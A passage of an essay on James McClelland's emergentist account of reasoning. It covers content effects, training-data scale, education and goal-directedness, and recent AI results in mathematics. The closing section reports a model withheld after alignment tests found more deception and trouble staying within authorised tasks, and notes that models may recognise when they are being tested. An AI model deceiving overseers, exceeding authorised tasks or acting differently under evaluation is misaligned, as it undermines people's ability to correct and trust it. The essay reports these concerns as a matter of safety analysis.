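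The researchers recruited 625 people in the United Kingdom and gave each of them one problem from each task. After poor results on the Wason task, they recruited another 360 and offered a bonus for a right answer. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a guess among the six possible pairs had a one-in-six chance of being right. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Large models generally did better than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

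McClelland told Stanford HAI that people and models alike "are not pure logic machines". That is a fair reading of the results, but they do not show that people and models reason by the same mechanism. The models learned from human writing and may have copied human mistakes, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. The errors also differed, with people tending to pick the two cards that the rule mentions and models more often picking a card to which the rule did not apply.

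The study is better evidence on whether a neural network needs a separate symbolic system for careful reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues found that asking a strong model to write out its steps could raise its accuracy on arbitrary rules without such a system. Many researchers had believed that a neural network alone could supply only fast, intuitive answers.

Newer models support this. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define the content effect in terms of accuracy, A, on four kinds of syllogism:

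CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

When Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open-weight model, answered immediately, its four accuracies gave an effect of ½ [(97.3 − 60.9) + (97.1 − 90.8)], or about 21 percentage points. When it reasoned step by step, the effect fell to 1.4 points and overall accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. A defender of symbols could reply that the written steps are strings of symbols, although a network produces them.

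Bertolazzi and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity when it was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid", which gave them a direction in the space of possible activity. They did the same for "true" and "false" statements. The two directions overlapped considerably, with a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity could change its answer about an argument from invalid to valid. The network therefore has something like a concept of validity that overlaps with its concept of truth, as one would expect from McClelland's view.

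The effect has not disappeared from the Wason task. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models 80 problems with rules about duties, such as nurses wearing gloves when there is blood, and 80 with arbitrary rules. The models below had all had training in step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
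|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |

In earlier studies, fewer than 10% of people solved the arbitrary version. These open-weight models date from 2025, and stronger models may have a smaller gap.

People can struggle even with a realistic rule. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) tested people and language models on a problem about an airline agent checking passports. In English, 19% of people solved it, while GPT-4o solved it in about 85% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in every attempt. In Russian, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 45%, slightly below that of the Russian-speaking participants. The logic was the same in both languages, so GPT-4o had not learned it as a rule that applies regardless of wording.

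### A hundred thousand times more language

Learning with so little built-in structure takes a great deal of data. McClelland's figure, that language models train on about 100,000 times more language than a person encounters, is roughly right for some comparisons. Griffiths and colleagues put a human learner's experience at 10 million to 100 million words, and say that developers routinely train large models on trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a model that learns from 10 trillion words, the ratios are:

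10¹³ / 10⁸ = 100,000

10¹³ / 10⁷ = 1,000,000

For a model that learns from one trillion words, both ratios are ten times smaller.

McClelland exaggerated when he told the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute podcast that ten trillion words is 100,000 times more than a person "could experience in their lifetime". A person who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 4.2 billion words in 80 years. Ten trillion words would fill about 2,400 such lifetimes, so the gap is still very large.

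The comparison is also not quite fair to the machines, because a language model learns many languages and a vast number of facts, while a child can see and touch what people are talking about. But these differences explain only part of the gap. Networks trained on as much language as a child receives are much less impressive, and networks trained on first-person video do not yet have strong symbolic abilities either.

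McClelland partly blames backpropagation. In his example for Stanford HAI, a model predicts that John likes coffee with cream and "sugar", then reads that he likes it with cream and honey. It should learn that John has unusual taste, but it may instead make "sugar" a little less likely for everyone. It then needs many more sentences about people who take sugar to undo this. He thinks that the brain is much better at finding the right connections to change, and that neuroscientists do not yet know how.

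McClelland identified this weakness in 2009, when he wrote that the prediction approach may impose too little constraint. Trained models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their context, so they do have useful constraints, but they acquire them from an enormous amount of text. People need far less, and some of their constraints may be innate. McClelland allows that genes lay down a rough pattern of connections between brain areas. He and Lake therefore agree that something is built in but differ over how much.

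### Hybrids, proofs and programs

McClelland's 2009 example of a hybrid was SAL, which joined John Anderson's ACT-R and Randall O'Reilly's neural network architecture, LEABRA, in a single model of the mind. Some recent hybrids address the content effect directly. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on syllogisms, one component translates each sentence into a logical formula. Prover9, a conventional theorem-proving program, then determines whether the conclusion follows. Prover9 contains no information about students or professors, so the plausibility of a conclusion cannot affect its result, although a mistake in the translation still can.

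*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) also uses formal verification, because earlier research had found that language models contain a circuit for syllogisms but that other components, which carry beliefs about the world, interfere with it. On this account, networks do learn logic, and the symbolic program is meant to prevent errors caused by that interference.

When a language model runs programs or writes formal proofs, the network decides what to try and writes each step, and a conventional program carries out or checks the steps. Using a calculator does not make a person's brain a hybrid, and such systems are similarly consistent with McClelland's vision of a sub-symbolic mind. They also support the engineers who favour hybrids, because it is the checker that guarantees a proof is correct. Developers also use symbolic checkers during training to identify the reasoning that a network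 should learn from, so symbols can shape a network that contains no symbolic part.

A fair test of emergence is how well a network reasons without a theorem prover. Qwen3-14B scored 96.7% on syllogisms this way, which is good evidence that networks can manage short arguments by themselves. Long proofs are harder. A network that gets each step right 99% of the time and never detects its mistakes has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without an error.

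## Culture, education and goals of one's own

Networks that reason without a theorem prover learned to do so largely from the writing of people, most of whom had been to school. In 2009 McClelland thought that a human-like machine might need to draw on "nurturance, culture, and education". He pointed out that even in a baby's first few months, when its only company is its family, many changes in thought, feeling and language depend on experience. He gave the subject one paragraph, citing "Autonomous mental development by robots and animals", an earlier article he co-wrote. The subject has since become central to his account of what machines lack.

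### Tools for thought

In his chapter on "the AI of our dreams", McClelland compares the AI systems of about 2021 with Dana, a fictional PhD student. Dana relies on what he calls tools for thought, invented systems such as number notation, logic and geometry that people learn and then think with. Some societies have only a few words for quantities. Europeans used Roman numerals for most of the first millennium, and multiplying XLVII by XXIII is much harder than multiplying 47 by 23 in base ten. A person who can work out 47 × 23 on paper owes much of that ability to the people who invented the notation.

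In a short 2022 paper, *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks*, McClelland asks how a network could come to match a pioneering scientist. He thinks such scientists succeed mainly by recognising an unsolved problem and then working on it for weeks or years. Newton did this with gravity, and Rumelhart did it when he saw that neural networks had no method for learning arbitrary nonlinear computations. McClelland argues that networks would need to be immersed in the tools of science and mathematics and to become goal-directed.

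McClelland uses "immersion" to mean more than learning rules for rearranging symbols. His example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's proof of Pythagoras's theorem. The proof places four copies of a right-angled triangle, with short sides a and b and long side c, inside a square whose sides are a + b long. One arrangement leaves two square gaps, with areas a² and b². Moving one triangle into each corner leaves a single tilted square with area c². The triangles and the large square have not changed size, so the gaps have the same total area in both arrangements, and a² + b² = c². The proof lets a reader see why the theorem is true, and McClelland wanted networks to learn from arguments like this, including their diagrams.

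A goal-directed system represents a goal, compares its situation with that goal, and organises its activity to reach it. Young children do this when they bake cookies with someone or build a toy ice cream parlour. McClelland's main illustration is a puzzle called "two not touch", in which the solver puts two x's in each row, column and outlined region of a grid so that no two touch, even diagonally.

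Suppose one region is a vertical strip of three cells. Its two x's must go at the ends, or they would touch. They use up the column's allowance, so every other cell in the column must be empty. The solver can turn this into a general rule that if all the cells still available in a region lie in one column, that column has no x's outside the region. The solver may then adopt the subgoal of finding cells that cannot hold an x and marking them with dots. McClelland worked out these points for himself while practising, and can explain them to someone else in a sentence or two. The AI systems he knew in 2021 would have needed a programmer to build in much of the solution, or a vast number of practice games.

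McClelland suspected that better experience would not be enough for networks. Goal-directed behaviour in people depends on connected regions of the frontal and parietal lobes, and his "hunch" was that networks would need several architectural innovations beyond the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### Two studies of learners

If people learn to think systematically through education, those with less education should find it harder to learn a new systematic skill. Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, looked for this link using Sudoku, where every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. They taught an elimination strategy. If a column still needs a 1, and a 1 elsewhere in the grid rules out every empty cell but one, the 1 goes in that cell.

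The researchers screened out everyone who had played Sudoku or showed skill at it, which left 271 of the 1,985 people who entered the study online. Each worked through one example, which deliberately included no general rule. They then did 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake, and 64 test puzzles.

Only 88 people, about a third, reliably learned the strategy during practice. Most of the others ended up guessing between the two most likely digits and were right half the time. The researchers estimated that more than half of the successful learners were using a successful strategy by the third practice puzzle, and 94% by the tenth. New digits made no detectable difference to them, and switching between columns and rows mainly slowed them down for a while.

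For comparison, the researchers trained a type of neural network that can reach expert level at Sudoku. Given the same narrow range of examples, it needed about 100,000 presentations and then failed completely on unfamiliar digits. But the adults had decades of experience and the network started with none, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of prior learning than for any advantage in the brain's design.

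Forty participants had taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school, and none of them was among the 88 who succeeded. If schooling were unrelated to success, we would expect about 13 of the 40 to have succeeded. This fits McClelland's view, but the courses may not have caused the difference, because people who take them may differ in other ways. The two courses also accounted for only about 15% of the variation in how many puzzles people solved.

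In the other study, the researchers assigned the teaching at random, which makes it better evidence of cause. Mickey and McClelland (2025), in *Grounding mathematics in an integrated conceptual structure, part I*, began with two rules of trigonometry:

sin(−θ) = −sin(θ)

cos(−θ) = cos(θ)

The identities cos(−θ) = cos(θ) and sin(−θ) = −sin(θ) look arbitrary as strings of symbols, since the minus sign stays in one and disappears in the other. Both are easy to see on the unit circle, a circle of radius 1 centred where the axes cross. An angle is a rotation from the circle's rightmost point, and the cosine and sine are how far across and how far up the rotated point lies. Equal rotations up and down end equally far across but at opposite heights. Even so, Stanford undergraduates who had studied trigonometry got only 36% of the simplest cos(−θ) problems right. Among students who made little use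 of the circle, most errors came from "pulling out the minus sign".

The researchers then gave 70 other students a short refresher lesson, with 35 learning bare rules and 35 learning the same relationships on the unit circle. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a right answer were after the lesson:

| Lesson | Problems covered in the lesson | Problems not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3.5 | 1.2 |
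| Unit circle | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The improvement of 1.2 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, even though the rules were enough to solve every problem. For example, a student could simplify cos(−40 − 180) by applying one rule to remove the minus signs and another to deal with the 180. Students who had learned only the rules did not get better at combining them.

In a third study, with 64 students, the unit circle clearly helped with untaught problems involving half-turns but gave mixed results for quarter-turns. The students attended a highly selective university, and the lesson was only a reminder for them. One student reported always using rules and never the circle, but when asked to think aloud, rotated a hand and described the angle shifting across. Mickey and McClelland conclude that the circle gives the rules a meaning, which makes them easier to extend.

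### Whether training is an education

Language models train on textbooks, proofs, arguments and explanations, so they absorb tools for thought. In 2022 McClelland noted that networks trained on mathematical web pages and scientific articles had reached a new level of success in solving problems. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and use feedback to favour good answers over bad ones. This is somewhat like school, where students read, then do exercises and have them marked.

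In ordinary training, a network receives only a measure of its error or a reward, which is much cruder feedback than a teacher gives. When a participant in the Sudoku study put a 7 in the wrong cell, the tutorial explained which other 7 ruled it out. A user can explain a mistake to a model in conversation, which is closer to tutoring, but the model usually loses the explanation along with the context. Nam and McClelland reported in 2024 that training models on explanations had brought only modest gains, and thought that models needed more human-like ways to rely on explanations.

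Nurturance is harder to find in the training of a language model. A baby learns from people who respond to it and care what happens to it, and its feelings develop along with its language. A model has had no childhood, though it may have read a great deal about childhood. Whether this matters depends on the ability. Models have become very good at mathematics without nurturance, but McClelland included emotional and social capacities among those that depend on early experience.

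McClelland wrote in 2009 that success may rely on systems that can "exploit these influences". By that standard, language models largely meet the requirement for culture and partly meet the one for education. Their progress supports his belief that experience is very important, since much of their ability comes from training on material people produced. It supports his comparison with children less strongly, because children learn from far less language and from people who adapt to them.

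### The programmer as the real agent

A teacher does not usually get the credit for a former student's discoveries, but McClelland has credited the abilities of machines to the people who made them. In 2009 he hedged his remark that the real intelligent agent was the human programmer, but in the chapter of about 2021 he attributes the abilities of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to the brilliance of its designers. They chose its objective function, the mathematical expression that defines good performance. AlphaGo had "no will of its own", and all its learning served to increase that score.

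In *Where Intelligence Really Comes From*, which introduces their 2025 book *The Emergent Mind*, Suri and McClelland no longer hedge: "The real intelligence is still the intelligence of engineers designing these systems." They also say that today's models seem to be passively driven by their inputs, whereas people act on goals.

This remark is hard to reconcile with the book's main idea, emergence, and with its claim that AI advanced only once researchers stopped writing out the rules. Engineers choose a network's design, data and objective, but they do not write down what it learns and often cannot explain how it reaches an answer. The remark was fair about Deep Fritz, whose programmers supplied its chess knowledge, but it is much less fair about a model that proves a theorem its engineers could not prove.

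### Solving a problem and choosing one

In 2022, McClelland made a more testable claim, that "identifying the problem to be solved and organizing an effort to solve it" was still the work of a system's human designers. One part of this claim has held up better than the other.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63% of these groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

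Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. On average, each result took about three hours of the computing that an ordinary ChatGPT Pro user gets. Nobody told the model which lemma to try next or when to give up on an approach, so it had to organise the effort itself. McClelland's puzzle solver does the same, but the model did it on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. McClelland had described this as a challenge for the next 25 years, but it took only four years.

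OpenAI's model still worked from a list of problems that people chose. After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all his strange identities. Unlike the model, though, Ramanujan picked his own identities to prove.

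Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a similar case. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Computer scientists widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. Without human input, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in n, though it was answering a question people had been asking for decades.

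Solving problems and choosing them overlap somewhat, since a model working on a long proof must also come up with many smaller problems and select which to pursue. Still, choosing a useful lemma is easier than choosing a research programme, because one can check whether the lemma helps prove the theorem.

Research on AI itself involves more open-ended choices. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. But even at half that share, Claude would be organising a substantial amount of research, a task McClelland had considered beyond machines' abilities.

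Models are worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it.

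It is a small test in one field, and the human figure shows that experts often disagree too. But the contrast with mathematics makes sense, because programs can check proofs and so give a model plenty of reliably marked practice. No program can reliably check whether a question will seem important in ten years. Scientists learn to judge this partly from supervisors and colleagues, and it may be the part of McClelland's "education" that machines have received least.

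### Goals and control

A model that picked its own research problems might still not have goals of its own, since it might choose them to serve a purpose that its developer had set. McClelland writes that human goals are not "entirely our own" either. Dana's project grew out of both Dana's interests and McClelland's. Soldiers and health workers serve ends that others share or have set for them, and many great innovators have worked for something they thought greater than themselves.

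For this reason he doubts that discovery requires full autonomy. AlphaGo made a move that no human had anticipated, although it had no will. He thinks deciding to look for an explanation of something puzzling may take some independence, but not necessarily the kind that sets a machine against its creators. Mathematics done in 2026 supports him by showing that a model can make important discoveries while pursuing goals that people gave it.

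In 2009 McClelland called computers tools and did not discuss whether they could be dangerous. By the later chapter, he thought people should be wary of losing control of AI, but he was more worried about "nefarious human uses". He was also cautiously optimistic that people could build systems with goals that benefit others.

Suri and McClelland are more concerned. They see nothing about goals that would prevent machines from developing their own, and they think AI must become goal-directed to gain flexibility. They call this a "double-edged sword", because machines that set their own goals would raise "existential issues". They attribute people's behaviour to biology and circumstances rather than to some inner good or evil, so they think people need safeguards and incentives to behave well, and that machines will too.

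The essay does not name particular safeguards, and the comparison between people and machines has limits. Laws and reputations restrain people partly because people fear punishment and because one person can do only a limited amount. A machine may not fear punishment, and its owner can run many copies of it.

Control is also worth worrying about before machines have their own goals, because a system can cause harm by pursuing an assigned goal in ways that nobody authorised. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble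 staying within authorised tasks, neither of which requires the kind of will that McClelland found missing in AlphaGo.

Withholding the model worked as a safeguard in this case, but it depended on the company's willingness to delay its own product and on tests that revealed the problem. Such tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them.
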